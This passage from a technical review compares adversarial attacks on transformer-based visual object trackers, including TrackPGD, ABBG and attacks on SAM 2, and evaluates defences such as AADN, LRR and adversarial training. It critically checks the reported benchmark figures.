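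Closely related trackers can differ in which attack hurts them most. SPARK was the strongest attack on TransT-SEG on VOT2022, while RTAA was the strongest on TransT on GOT-10k. The change of benchmark cannot fully explain this difference, because SPARK was also stronger than RTAA against TransT-M in the follow-up tests on GOT-10k. SPARK reduced TransT-M's average overlap to 0.116, and RTAA reduced it to 0.173.

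### A second study of TransT and MixFormer

*Security in Transformer Visual Trackers* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested TransT and MixFormer with three of the same attacks. The table gives success on OTB100, expected average overlap on VOT2018 and average overlap on GOT-10k.

| Benchmark | Tracker | Clean | Cooling-Shrinking | IoU attack | RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | TransT | 0.690 | 0.661 | 0.625 | 0.018 |
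| OTB100 | MixFormer | 0.696 | 0.640 | 0.555 | 0.047 |
| VOT2018 | TransT | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.160 | 0.014 |
| VOT2018 | MixFormer | 0.180 | 0.162 | 0.110 | 0.007 |
| GOT-10k | TransT | 0.720 | 0.702 | 0.529 | 0.046 |
| GOT-10k | MixFormer | 0.716 | 0.680 | 0.554 | 0.048 |

The two studies have similar results for TransT. On GOT-10k, its score fell by 26.5 per cent under the IoU attack here and by 26.4 per cent in the replication study, and its score under RTAA was almost the same in both. The results for MixFormer differ more, with its score falling by 22.6 per cent under the IoU attack here but only 10.2 per cent in the replication study. The two teams may have used different versions of MixFormer, since its clean scores also differ (0.716 and 0.696), or the attack's random starting points may have affected the results.

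The RTAA results for MixFormer are puzzling because the replication study lists that pairing as impossible. Ye and colleagues call RTAA a white-box attack but do not explain where they got the candidate labels for MixFormer. They may have adapted the loss to its single box, or computed the perturbations on another tracker. A score near zero is plausible, given the effect of the later single-box attack on MixFormer, but the paper's description is not enough to reproduce it.

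The VOT2018 scores for MixFormer also look wrong. Without an attack, it failed 149 times and had an expected average overlap of 0.180. In other papers, the older SiamRPN++ failed about 50 times on the same videos and had an expected average overlap of about 0.41. MixFormer was among the leading trackers of 2022, so a fault in the set-up is more likely than a real weakness on this benchmark. Under RTAA, MixFormer failed 2,208 times, or about once every ten frames. Trackers restart five frames after each failure, so it typically lost the target again within about five frames of restarting. TransT failed 1,278 times, or about once every 16 frames.

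### Does stronger cross-attention make a tracker robust?

The replication study's abstract claims that newer transformer trackers with "stronger cross-attention modeling" are more robust to attack. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues describe TransT's cross-attention modeling as the lightest, MixFormer's as deeper and ROMTrack's as the heaviest. If the claim were right, TransT's performance should drop the most under attack and ROMTrack's the least.

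The next table gives the percentage losses from shared attacks on OTB100, GOT-10k and LaSOT. It includes every such attack that has results for both TransT and MixFormer and for which neither study used the trackers' gradients. One of these is AMGA, the transfer attack that Tian and colleagues computed on image classifiers.

| Attack and benchmark | Study | TransT | MixFormer | ROMTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
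| IoU attack, GOT-10k | Replication study | 26.4 | 10.2 | 18.1 |
| IoU attack, GOT-10k | Case study of two trackers | 26.5 | 22.6 | – |
| IoU attack, OTB100 | Case study of two trackers | 9.4 | 20.3 | – |
| Cooling-Shrinking, GOT-10k | Replication study | 6.1 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Cooling-Shrinking, GOT-10k | Case study of two trackers | 2.5 | 5.0 | – |
| Cooling-Shrinking, OTB100 | Case study of two trackers | 4.2 | 8.0 | – |
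| AMGA, OTB100 | Tian and colleagues | 31.6 | 43.8 | – |
| AMGA, LaSOT | Tian and colleagues | 28.7 | 36.9 | – |

In the replication study, the trackers' performance losses did not follow the predicted order under either attack. ROMTrack lost more than MixFormer under the IoU attack, and MixFormer lost more than TransT under the Cooling-Shrinking Attack. MixFormer lost more than TransT in six of the eight rows, and both exceptions come from the IoU attack on GOT-10k. Under the IoU attack on VOT2022, MixFormerM lost less than TransT-SEG with boxes but more with masks.

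DiMP and PrDiMP also fit the claim poorly. They have no cross-attention between a template and a search region, yet they lost a smaller share of their performance to the IoU attack on GOT-10k than any of the transformer trackers did.

Even a consistent order would be weak evidence, because the three transformer trackers also differ in how they extract features, choose the box and update their templates. The researchers used versions of MixFormer and ROMTrack trained for GOT-10k, but mention no such version of TransT. Any of these differences could change how much performance a tracker loses under attack. Testing the claim would require training one tracker several times, varying only the amount of cross-attention.

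### Newer trackers that share one network

*Distractors are the Real Enemy* comes closer to such a controlled comparison, though it varies memory instead of attention. It tests the same attack, DistractAttack, on SAM 2, a transformer model, and on five newer trackers based on SAM 2 that change how it uses its memory or the target's motion. The attack uses each tracker's own gradients, and all six trackers use the same large network.

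When DistractAttack perturbed the whole video, SAM2Long and DAM4SAM were slightly more resistant than the other trackers, and SAMURAI was the least resistant. SAM2Long follows several possible tracks at once, and DAM4SAM manages its memory to avoid distractors. Perturbing only the first frame did more damage to every tracker. DAM4SAM resisted this best, but its performance still fell sharply.

Network size mattered little. Under the whole-video attack, quality scores for four sizes of SAM 2 ranged from 0.387 to 0.420, with the largest model at 0.420.

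The same experiments include FAN, an older attack that Liang, Wei and colleagues designed for SiamFC. The researchers kept FAN's objective but optimised a separate perturbation for each video. With changes of at most 8 units throughout the video, FAN lowered the large SAM 2 model's quality score by 16 per cent, to 0.701. DistractAttack lowered it by 50 per cent with the same limit, so testing only FAN would have greatly overestimated SAM 2's robustness.

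## Gradient attacks built for transformer trackers

SPARK and RTAA could not use the gradients of MixFormer or ROMTrack because the two attacks' losses need labels for many candidates, and these trackers return a single box. The gradients still exist, so an attacker only needs a suitable loss.

The most obvious loss, the distance between the box under attack and the clean box, gives no direction for the first step because the two boxes are identical until the attack changes a pixel. Smoothed L1, a common loss for boxes, equals ½d² for a small difference d, so its slope is d, which is zero at the start. Adding a little random noise would start the search, but in an arbitrary direction. The attacker can instead attack another output, such as a mask of the target's shape, or push the predicted box toward false boxes.

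### TrackPGD tries to flip every pixel of the mask

*TrackPGD* (Nokabadi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) attacks the tracker's predicted mask, which gives each pixel a probability p of belonging to the target. The attacker has no annotation for the current frame, so TrackPGD treats the tracker's mask from the previous frame as the ground truth, G, and tries to swap target and background.

The method builds on SegPGD, an attack on networks that sort every pixel of an image into classes. If M is the mask under attack and the frame has H by W pixels, SegPGD's loss is

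L_Seg(M, G) = ((1 − λ)/HW)·L_pos + (λ/HW)·L_neg.

L_pos is the cross-entropy over the pixels that the network still classifies correctly, and L_neg is the cross-entropy over those it already gets wrong. The weight λ changes during the attack. For a target pixel, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixel's raw score is 1 − p in magnitude, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. The slope is therefore 0.1 for a pixel at p = 0.9 and 0.9 for a pixel the attack has already pushed down to p = 0.1. Without the weights, most of the gradient would come from pixels the attack had already flipped.

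A tracker's mask has only two classes, and most pixels are background. In a search region 200 pixels wide, a target of 60 by 40 pixels fills 6 per cent of the area. TrackPGD uses both classes by subtracting the loss under swapped labels:

L_Δ = L_Seg(M, G) − L_Seg(M, 1 − G).

When λ is 0.5, a target pixel contributes log((1 − p)/p), apart from a constant factor. The slope of this expression with respect to the raw score is the same for every pixel, so the attack pushes that score equally hard whether the prediction is confident or uncertain. RTAA's loss contains the same expression for candidates.

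To handle the imbalance, TrackPGD puts this difference inside a focal loss, which training programs use to give less weight to easy pixels such as plain background. If q is the probability that the tracker gives to a pixel's presumed correct label, the full loss is

L = λ₁·α·(1 − q)^γ·L_Δ + λ₂·(1 − 2·IoU(M, G)).

The focal factor suits a loss that is never negative, but L_Δ can be negative. With γ = 2 and λ = 0.5, their product is about −0.02 for a pixel at q = 0.9 and −0.08 at q = 0.7, so raising the loss would make the tracker more certain of that pixel. This may be why Nokabadi and colleagues choose whichever sign of TrackPGD's step gives the stronger attack on each tracker.

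TrackPGD takes ten steps per frame, like the versions of SPARK and RTAA it is compared with. Unlike them, it starts each frame from the clean image and doesn't reuse noise from earlier frames.

The difference loss clearly strengthens the attack. On DAVIS2016, a set of videos with annotated masks, MixFormerM's average mask overlap was 85.8 per cent without an attack. It fell to 52.9 per cent when the loss used only the presumed labels, 37.3 per cent when it used only the swapped labels, and 30.3 per cent when it used the difference. Such scores contain some noise. In another test, Nokabadi and colleagues multiplied a single loss term by various constants, which cannot change the sign of a gradient and so should not change the attack, but the scores still moved by up to 0.9 points.

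### What TrackPGD did to four trackers

Nokabadi and colleagues compared TrackPGD with the IoU attack on VOT2022, using two trackers that output masks, OSTrackSTS and MixFormerM. These trackers add the mask network AlphaRefine to OSTrack and MixFormer, respectively.

| Tracker | Attack | Expected average overlap | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormerM | None | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
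| MixFormerM | IoU attack | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| MixFormerM | TrackPGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| OSTrackSTS | None | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| OSTrackSTS | IoU attack | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| OSTrackSTS | TrackPGD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.86 |

These results are weak evidence about the transformers. TrackPGD perturbed only the crop that AlphaRefine received and left the tracking network's own search region clean. An attacker who alters the video cannot perturb one without the other, because both crops come from the same frame. OSTrackSTS's robustness hardly changed, as expected if the tracker kept following the target while AlphaRefine drew bad masks. MixFormerM's robustness probably collapsed because its masks were bad enough for the benchmark to count the target as lost.

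TransT-SEG is a better test because one network predicts both its box and its mask. The comparison also includes RTS, a discriminative tracker that segments the whole frame. RTS is the only tracker in the paper without a transformer.

| Tracker | Attack | GOT-10k average overlap | UAV123 success | UAV123 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransT-SEG | None | 0.719 | 0.670 | 85.9% |
| TransT-SEG | SPARK | 0.120 | 0.050 | 7.4% |
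| TransT-SEG | RTAA | 0.127 | 0.058 | 7.7% |
| TransT-SEG | TrackPGD | 0.139 | 0.135 | 20.5% |
| RTS | None | 0.736 | 0.666 | 87.3% |
| RTS | TrackPGD | 0.292 | 0.427 | 67.4% |

Attacking TransT-SEG's mask also severely degraded its bounding box, though attacking the box candidates directly worked slightly better. RTS lost 60 per cent of its average overlap on GOT-10k and 36 per cent of its success score on UAV123, while TransT-SEG lost about 80 per cent on both measures. Two trackers are too few to show that transformers are more fragile, but this comparison provides no evidence that they are less fragile.

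### ABBG builds false boxes around the predicted one

TrackPGD needs a tracker that outputs masks. The Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation attack (ABBG) needs only one predicted box. From a prediction (x, y, w, h), Nokabadi and colleagues generate 1,024 false boxes:

xᵢ = x + Tₓᵢ, yᵢ = y + T_yᵢ, wᵢ = w·sᵢ, hᵢ = h·sᵢ.

At every step, ABBG draws new offsets T between 0.1 and 0.4 and scale factors s between 0.7 and 0.9. It keeps the false boxes that overlap the prediction most, apparently the top 80 per cent, or about 819 boxes. The loss is the sum of the smooth L1 distances from the prediction to these boxes. None of the distances is zero, so the gradient has a direction from the start. ABBG takes ten steps and limits the perturbation to 10 units per colour value.

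The paper does not give the unit of the offsets. If they are fractions of the box's size, the false boxes for a 60 by 40 pixel prediction are shifted 6 to 24 pixels right and 4 to 16 pixels down, and are 42 to 54 pixels wide. As printed, no offset is negative and no scale factor exceeds 1, so all the false boxes differ from the prediction in the same directions. A single smaller, shifted box should therefore give nearly the same first step, and the paper doesn't test whether the other 1,023 help.

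Nokabadi and colleagues compared ABBG with the other three gradient attacks on TransT-M, the only tracker in their study that all four can attack. The last column gives the structural similarity between the perturbed and clean search regions on VOT2022.

| Attack on TransT-M | GOT-10k average overlap | VOT2022 expected average overlap | UAV123 success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.542 | 0.697 | – |
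| SPARK | 0.116 | 0.009 | 0.056 | 94.4% |
| RTAA | 0.173 | 0.052 | 0.083 | 60.1% |
| TrackPGD | 0.388 | 0.172 | 0.264 | 64.0% |
| ABBG | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 89.5% |

ABBG lowers every score in the table more than the other attacks do, but its lead over SPARK on VOT2022 is tiny, and SPARK's noise is fainter. SPARK lowers precision on UAV123 slightly further, to 6.8 per cent compared with 7.9 per cent for ABBG. RTAA and TrackPGD are less effective, and their noise is much easier to see. TrackPGD is also weaker here than it was on TransT-SEG, perhaps because its loss weights need tuning for each tracker.

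The paper's percentages for UAV123 contain errors. It lists drops in success of 57.8 per cent for RTAA and 26.1 per cent for TrackPGD, but the drops calculated from its raw scores are 88.1 and 62.1 per cent.

The paper claims a consistent budget because each method may change a colour value by up to 10 units per update, but similarities between 60 and 94 per cent show that the budgets were not equal in practice. It also reports L1 norms of 70 for SPARK, 96 for ABBG, 113 for RTAA and 123 for TrackPGD, but doesn't explain their scale, so only the order is informative.

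Neither the TrackPGD paper nor the ABBG paper reports the time per frame, but both attacks run the tracker forwards and backwards ten times. In Liang and colleagues' tests of API, RTAA slowed AVTrack by about 205 milliseconds per frame. AVTrack is a light tracker built for drones, so ten steps on MixFormer would probably take longer. On that estimate, neither attack would keep up with live video.

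### How much of the resistance remains

Under the IoU attack, which sees only a tracker's predicted boxes, TransT-M kept 80 per cent of its average overlap on GOT-10k, ROMTrack 82 per cent and MixFormer 90 per cent. Under ABBG, which uses the tracker's gradients, they kept 3.7, 0.8 and 0.3 per cent respectively. MixFormer therefore lost the least of the three under the IoU attack but the most under ABBG. Ye and colleagues also report success rates above 90 per cent for white-box attacks on transformer trackers.

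MixFormer's average overlap of 0.002 implies that it fails almost immediately. If the test videos are about as long as GOT-10k's validation videos, which average 117 frames, the overlap summed over a whole video is about a quarter of what one perfectly tracked frame would contribute. The box must leave the target, or shrink to almost nothing, at about the first attacked frame. MixFormer has no penalty on jumps or size changes to prevent this. The TransT family usually applies one, which may be why TransT-M kept slightly more of its score, though the trackers differ in many other ways.

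Siamese trackers had not done worse in the replication study by Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues, where RTAA cut the average overlap of both TransT and two Siamese trackers by more than 90 per cent. ABBG's tests do not include a Siamese tracker or random noise of the same size, so they cannot show which family is more robust or how much of the damage comes from using the gradient. They do show that the high scores of MixFormer and ROMTrack under older attacks depended on the attacker not using their gradients. Keeping a tracker's weights secret may preserve that resistance, but the low-frequency query attack on GRM shows that it can fail even then.

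### Attacks on gates, tokens and attention

A loss can also act inside the network, whatever the tracker outputs. API, the generator that attacks drone trackers, flips the gates that decide which transformer blocks run. Liang and colleagues train it to minimise the average of

sign(l_clean)·l_adv,

where l_clean is a gate's raw score on the clean frame and l_adv its score under attack. If a gate's clean score is 2, the block runs, and the loss falls as the attacked score drops below zero. For a gate at −2, the loss falls as the score rises above zero. Another part of the loss turns the features of the search region's tokens away from their clean direction.

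API also uses attention to place its noise. The generator computes a self-attention map over its own tokens, then applies the full perturbation to the highest-scoring ones and half-strength noise to the rest. Removing this selection raised AVTrack's success on DTB70 under attack from 8.2 to 19.8 per cent.

API flipped fewer than 12.7 per cent of the gate decisions in AVTrack's blocks 2 to 5, but 89.3 per cent from block 6 onward. The paper's explanation is that the perturbation grows as it passes through the network. The later gates' scores might also be closer to their thresholds, and flip rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

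The attack worked equally well on SGLATrack, whose success on DTB70 fell from 65.1 to 8.9 per cent. LGTrack, which has gates in only three blocks, fell from 65.1 to 37.6 per cent. Its smaller loss supports the view that gates are a weakness.

*Distractors are the Real Enemy* uses attention to find where SAM 2 might go wrong. In each frame, SAM 2 proposes several masks and selects one. As its confidence falls, the proposed masks differ more and its attention spreads away from the target. DistractAttack collects regions that receive this stray attention, appear in the rejected masks, or have features similar to the target's. It then trains the perturbation to move the mask onto these regions.

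In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, SAM 2's quality score was 0.420 under the full whole-video attack. The score rose to 0.501 without the attention evidence and to 0.591 without the rejected masks. With a loss that only erased the target's mask, it was 0.631. Directing the tracker to another location made this attack stronger, as it did in Nakka and Salzmann's attack on Siamese trackers.

The number of optimisation steps also affects how strong an attack is. DistractAttack cut the tracker's score to 0.501 after five steps, 0.420 after ten and 0.343 after fifteen. Running TrackPGD for ten steps may therefore also understate its strength.

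The most direct attack on attention comes from object detection. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) takes the pre-softmax attention scores that a detection transformer computes on the clean image and replaces the rows for object tokens with false ones. It then optimises a bounded perturbation to bring the network's real attention closer to these fixed false rows. The loss doesn't use the detector's output. A similar loss could be applied to MixFormer or ROMTrack without any candidates, but the paper tests only detectors, so its effect on a tracker is unknown.

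### Trackers that output coordinates as a sequence

SeqTrack and ARTrack output a bounding box as a sequence of four tokens for its position and size, and each token depends on the ones before it (*Beyond Traditional Single Object Tracking*, 2024). ARTrack also takes the sequences from several earlier frames as input.

No published attack appears to have used the gradients of SeqTrack, ARTrack or ODTrack (which carries memory between frames). AMGA degraded SeqTrack's performance, but it is a transfer attack and did not use SeqTrack's gradients.

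Sequence outputs should not be hard to attack. The tracker gives every possible token a probability before choosing one, and an attacker could use the gradients of these probabilities even though the choice itself is discrete and has no useful gradient. The attack could lower the probability of the correct x coordinate and raise that of a false one, much as older attacks did with candidates. An error in x would then affect the tokens that follow it. In ARTrack, the false box would move the search region and also enter the input for later frames.

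Attacks on multi-object trackers suggest how an attacker might exploit memory like ODTrack's. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* attacks trackers that pass a learned state for each object from frame to frame. One of its methods creates false tracks until they fill the tracker's fixed number of states, and another breaks the link between an object's state in one frame and the next. Together they lowered a combined detection and identity score by up to about 30 points. The first method doesn't apply to a single-object tracker, which has no pool of states to fill, but the second might make it lose the target even while the target is still inside the search region.

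## Defences by cleaning the frame and by retraining the tracker

Developers have tried two main ways to protect a tracker. Purification processes each frame to remove any perturbation before it reaches the tracker, and leaves the tracker's weights unchanged. Adversarial training includes perturbed images in the training data, so that the tracker learns to find the target despite the perturbations. Altered frames aren't marked as such in deployment, so either defence also has to work on clean video.

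### RTAA's defence runs the attack in reverse

Jia and colleagues published a defence together with RTAA, their frame-by-frame gradient attack. RTAA takes the tracker's last box as the truth and adds the gradient of a loss L_adv that rises as the tracker's predictions move away from that box. The defence computes the same loss on the incoming frame I and subtracts its gradient:

Iₘ₊₁ = Iₘ − Trunc(β·∂L_adv/∂I).

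Trunc caps the change at each step, and β sets the size of that change. After several steps, the tracker receives the resulting frame. The defence also scales its estimated perturbation and subtracts it from the next frame as a starting point. It can change each colour value by at most 5 units, half the attack's limit of 10.

The defence lowers L_adv, which raises the scores of candidates near the last box, whatever that box contains. This helps while the box is on the target, but once the box has drifted onto the road, it raises the scores of candidates there instead. Jia and colleagues describe the defence as estimating and eliminating the unknown perturbation, although the rule doesn't compare the frame with a clean one.

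The table gives expected average overlap on VOT2018.

| Tracker | Clean | Clean, defended | Attacked | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaSiamRPN | 0.380 | 0.384 | 0.097 | 0.195 |
| RT-MDNet | 0.176 | 0.179 | 0.076 | 0.110 |

Both trackers recovered about a third of the performance they had lost. On VOT2016, the defence lowered DaSiamRPN's score on clean video from 0.439 to 0.418, although the paper claims that the defence also improves tracking on clean video.

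The OTB100 results are probably worse than they look. The paper reports that the defence restored DaSiamRPN's success to 0.721, above its clean score of 0.655. However, the 0.721 may be precision, because the same passage gives a clean "success" of 0.880, which must be precision.

Jia and colleagues tested the defence only against their own attack. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *LRR*, later ran the published code on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 against four attacks. On OTB100, the defence raised precision under RTAA from 32.7 to 76.5 per cent but lowered clean precision from 91.4 to 72.0. The defended tracker did worse than the undefended one in 11 of 12 tests against the other three attacks (the IoU attack, the Cooling-Shrinking Attack and SPARK) across four benchmarks. These results may understate what the defence can do, because Chen and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method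 on a tracker it had not been tuned for. Still, a defence that favours the last box would probably struggle on clean video when the target moves.

### AADN puts a trained network in front of the tracker

In *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) train two U-Nets to clean the tracker's input, one for the template and one for search regions. A developer can use either or both parts of this defence, called AADN. Each U-Net takes an image that may be perturbed and outputs a repaired image for the tracker.

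The training perturbations attack both of the tracker's output heads, for scores and for boxes. The loss, which the paper calls Dua-Loss, adds the errors of the two:

L_Dua = L_cls + L_reg.

Each training step begins with random noise of up to 2.5 units per colour value. The noisy image passes through the U-Net and then through SiamRPN++, whose weights stay fixed. One gradient step of 2.5 units changes the noise to increase L_Dua. The new image passes through both networks again, and the U-Net's weights are updated to reduce L_Dua. Because the gradient runs through the U-Net as well as the tracker, the training noise is designed to get past the defence.

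Attacking both heads adds little compared with attacking the classification head alone. Under the Cooling-Shrinking Attack on search regions, the tracker's success on OTB100 was 0.561 when training used the full loss and 0.554 when it used only the classification error.

The next table shows success on OTB100 for SiamRPN++, which scored 0.695 on clean video without a defence. In each row, AADN cleans the same images that the Cooling-Shrinking Attack perturbs. The last column shows an adaptive attack, in which the attacker retrained the generator against AADN and the tracker together.

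| Images perturbed and cleaned | Clean, defended | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, defended | Adaptive attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.672 | 0.527 | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| Search regions | 0.640 | 0.349 | 0.561 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.644 | 0.324 | 0.559 | 0.403 |

AADN still helped against an attacker who had trained against it, but much less. Its benefit fell from 0.212 to 0.112 when the attack perturbed only the search region, and from 0.235 to 0.079 when it perturbed both images. The pattern was similar for DFA, another trained generator, which makes target and background features more alike. With both images perturbed, success was 0.355 without AADN, 0.555 with it, and 0.424 with it after the attacker had retrained DFA against it.

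The IoU attack unexpectedly became weaker when it was adapted to query the defended tracker instead of the undefended one. On VOT2018, the defended tracker's expected average overlap was 0.265 under the original attack and 0.334 under the adaptive one. A well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as the original, because the attacker can always ignore the defence and run the original attack. Both scores are also higher than the 0.245 that the defended tracker reached on clean video. The tests probably used different settings, and these figures are not good evidence that AADN resists query attacks.

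Another odd result may be a copying error. Wu and colleagues report that the VOT2018 failure score under the adaptive Cooling-Shrinking Attack on search regions rose from 1.147 without AADN to 1.573 with it, which they explain as a trade-off. But Yan and colleagues had reported 1.147 for the attack on the template and 2.074 for the attack on search regions. If Wu and colleagues swapped the two scores, AADN reduced failures here as well.

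How much AADN reduces tracking performance on clean video depends on which images it processes. Cleaning only the template has little effect. Cleaning search regions lowered success on LaSOT from 0.496 to 0.432 and expected average overlap on VOT2018 from 0.352 to 0.245, mostly because the tracker lost its target more often. Cleaning both images was slightly better than cleaning search regions alone. Wu and colleagues suggest that processing makes images slightly unnatural for the tracker, and that matching works better when the template and search region are unnatural in the same way.

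AADN also works on other trackers without retraining, but the benefit is small. Under the IoU attack on OTB100, it raised success from 0.490 to 0.517 for SiamRPN, from 0.533 to 0.556 for SiamMask and from 0.594 to 0.613 for Ocean. The gain for SiamRPN++ was 0.119, at least four times as large. The paper calls this transferability excellent, but tests it against only one attack and does not report how AADN affects these trackers on clean video.

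The defence adds 5.4 milliseconds per frame when it cleans both images. A later paper by several of the same researchers, *CMDN* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), presents a similar network for drone trackers.

### LRR redraws the search region

LRR, the defence by Chen and colleagues, reconstructs the search region without trying to identify the perturbation. It estimates each pixel from its neighbours and the same spot in recent frames, on the assumption that they are usually similar to it.

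An ordinary image stores one colour at each whole-number position. LRR instead uses a network that returns a colour for any coordinates p = (x, y, t), including points between pixels or between frames:

colour(p) = Σ_q w_q·f(z_q, distance(p, q)).

The sum runs over neighbouring pixels q. Each has a feature vector z_q and a weight w_q that depends on its position, and f is a small trained network. For a 3 by 3 neighbourhood in five frames, the sum would have 45 terms per pixel. LRR first combines the positions and then the frames, so the computation grows like 9 + 5 instead of 9 × 5.

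A second network shifts each pixel's coordinates slightly before LRR reads off the colour, using the features of the search region and a word for the target, such as "car". CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, picks the word by comparing the template with a list of category names. The word is supposed to keep the redrawn picture consistent with the target, since text contains no pixel noise. However, an attacker may also have altered the template from which CLIP picks the word. All four attacks in the tests left the template clean.

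Chen and colleagues trained LRR on about 490,000 short sequences perturbed with FGSM, the single-step gradient attack, using SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. They compared it with several alternatives on the same tracker. DISCO, originally a defence for image classifiers, also redraws an image from neighbouring pixels but uses only one frame. DiffPure adds random noise to a frame to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise step by step with a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images by removing noise.

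The table gives precision on OTB100 in per cent. The last column is the added delay per frame.

| Defence | Clean | RTAA | IoU attack | Cooling-Shrinking | SPARK | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 | – |
| RTAA's defence | 72.0 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 31.6 | 60.6 | 215 ms |
| LRR | 87.8 | 86.9 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 39 ms |
| DISCO | 86.0 | 86.3 | 78.6 | 83.6 | 85.7 | – |
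| DiffPure, 1 step | 87.9 | 52.3 | 78.5 | 83.5 | – | 146 ms |
| DiffPure, 50 steps | 88.2 | 54.2 | 79.0 | 84.3 | – | 3,391 ms |
| Shrinking to 30% and enlarging | 82.7 | 80.2 | 74.9 | 83.0 | 85.4 | – |
| JPEG at 90% quality | 90.1 | 66.1 | 77.1 | 58.7 | 85.9 | – |

LRR had the highest precision under all four attacks. On LaSOT, it raised precision under RTAA from 20.5 to 46.3 per cent, close to the 48.8 per cent on clean video. It recovered less of the lost precision under SPARK on TrackingNet, where precision rose from 29.6 to 55.1 per cent, compared with 69.4 per cent on clean video. It also raised the precision of ToMP-50, a transformer tracker, under RTAA on OTB100 from 61.8 to 90.0 per cent.

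Most of LRR's protection seems to come simply from redrawing the frame, as two other parts of the design add little. Without the word, LRR still reached 86.1 per cent under RTAA and 86.0 per cent under the Cooling-Shrinking Attack. With one frame instead of five, and without the second network, it reached 84.9 and 82.6 per cent respectively.

The attacks were also weaker than in other studies. RTAA left the tracker with 32.7 per cent precision in this study, whereas Jia and colleagues had reduced the same type of tracker to about 3 per cent. The IoU attack left it with 75.9 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent in the attack's original tests. Chen and colleagues used the targeted version of SPARK, although they measured whether the tracker lost its target.

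### What diffusion and simple resizing reveal

DiffPure is too slow for tracking. It takes over three seconds per frame at 50 steps, and its default is 100. Running 50 steps gave almost the same protection as running one. DiffPure worked well against the Cooling-Shrinking Attack but left precision under the RTAA attack at about 54 per cent. Chen and colleagues used its default settings, so a version tuned for tracking might do better.

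Shrinking a search region to 30 per cent of its size and enlarging it again needs no training, yet it raised precision under RTAA from 32.7 to 80.2 per cent, within 7 points of LRR. Milder resizing, to 70 per cent, reached 84.6 per cent under the Cooling-Shrinking Attack and 88.1 under SPARK. These attacks rely on fine detail that the tracker hardly needs, so almost any process that discards it disrupts them.

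The IoU attack was the exception, because strong resizing left precision slightly lower than with no defence. The attack starts from random noise and never uses the tracker's gradients, so its perturbations may depend less on fine detail. Strong resizing also blurs the target itself.

### Colour and thermal images together

Some trackers use a thermal camera alongside an ordinary one. A pedestrian who is invisible in the colour image at night may stand out clearly in the thermal image. The thermal video can also help against an attacker who controls only the colour video, because it stays clean and the tracker could rely on it instead.

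Adding thermal video as a second input to a tracker gives an attacker twice as many images to alter. The attacker can alter the thermal video alone, or make the two images indicate different target positions. A tracker that combines the images in a fixed way passes on corrupted features from one image even when the other is clean.

*Semantic Feature Purification for Adversarially-Aware RGB-T Tracking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SFPT, a defence that cleans the features inside the network instead of the pixels. A language model that can describe pictures supplies text about the target and the scene, which SFPT uses as a reference that pixel noise cannot directly change. Another module estimates how badly the images are disturbed, and the tracker gives the text more weight when the disturbance is worse.

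During training, Wang and colleagues perturb the colour image in some pairs and the thermal image in the others, so that the network does not learn to rely on one camera. In their ablation, perturbing all inputs in the same way instead lowered precision only from 70.4 to 70.1 per cent, while removing the text lowered it to 66.2 per cent.

The next table shows success on LasHeR, a benchmark of paired colour and thermal videos, when attacks change each colour value by up to 4 units. PGD is an iterative gradient attack closely related to BIM.

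| Perturbation | Tracker without SFPT | Tracker with SFPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | – |
| Gaussian noise | 44.1% | 55.0% |
| FGSM | 52.1% | 54.9% |
| Cooling-Shrinking | 54.0% | 55.7% |
| IoU attack | 29.5% | 43.3% |
| PGD | 21.3% | 30.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, SFPT keeps performance comparable to clean conditions at strengths of 1 and 4 units. At 4 units, the scores behind this claim are identical to those for Gaussian noise, so the claim appears to concern random noise. Against PGD, the defended tracker still scored 45 per cent below the undefended tracker's clean score.

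FGSM and the Cooling-Shrinking Attack did less damage than Gaussian noise, so they are weak tests of the defence. The paper reports no score for SFPT on clean video, so its effect on accuracy there is unknown. It also gives no figure for the delay SFPT adds, only a statement that the tracker's speed stays similar. Wang and colleagues do not say whether PGD's gradients passed through SFPT.

### Adversarial training with two inputs

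Adversarial training solves two problems at once. The inner problem finds the perturbation that does the most damage to the current network, and the outer problem changes the network's weights to reduce that damage. For a tracker f with weights θ, a template z, a search region x and the correct output y, the objective is

min over θ: E₍z,x,y₎ [ max over δ_z, δ_x: L( f_θ(z + δ_z, x + δ_x), y ) ], with ‖δ_z‖ ≤ ε_z and ‖δ_x‖ ≤ ε_x.

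AADN uses nearly the same objective, but θ stands for the U-Net's weights and the tracker stays fixed. It is therefore an adversarially trained purifier.

The developer has to choose the limits on the template perturbation, ε_z, and the search-region perturbation, ε_x. Setting either limit to zero leaves that input unperturbed during training. Yan and colleagues found that faint template perturbations did much less damage than search-region perturbations, which favours training on perturbed search regions. But a fixed template affects every later frame, and stronger one-shot attacks on it had reduced SiamRPN++'s precision on OTB100 to about a third.

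Training with only one input perturbed at a time may not protect a tracker against attacks on both. In the simplified calculation used for universal attacks, one term of the score, a·b, appears only when both inputs are perturbed, so this training never covers it. Li and colleagues' fake target seems to depend on that term. AADN's two U-Nets were trained separately, and its benefit against adaptive attacks was smallest when the attacker perturbed both inputs. That fits the argument, although attacks on both inputs are also harder to resist for other reasons.

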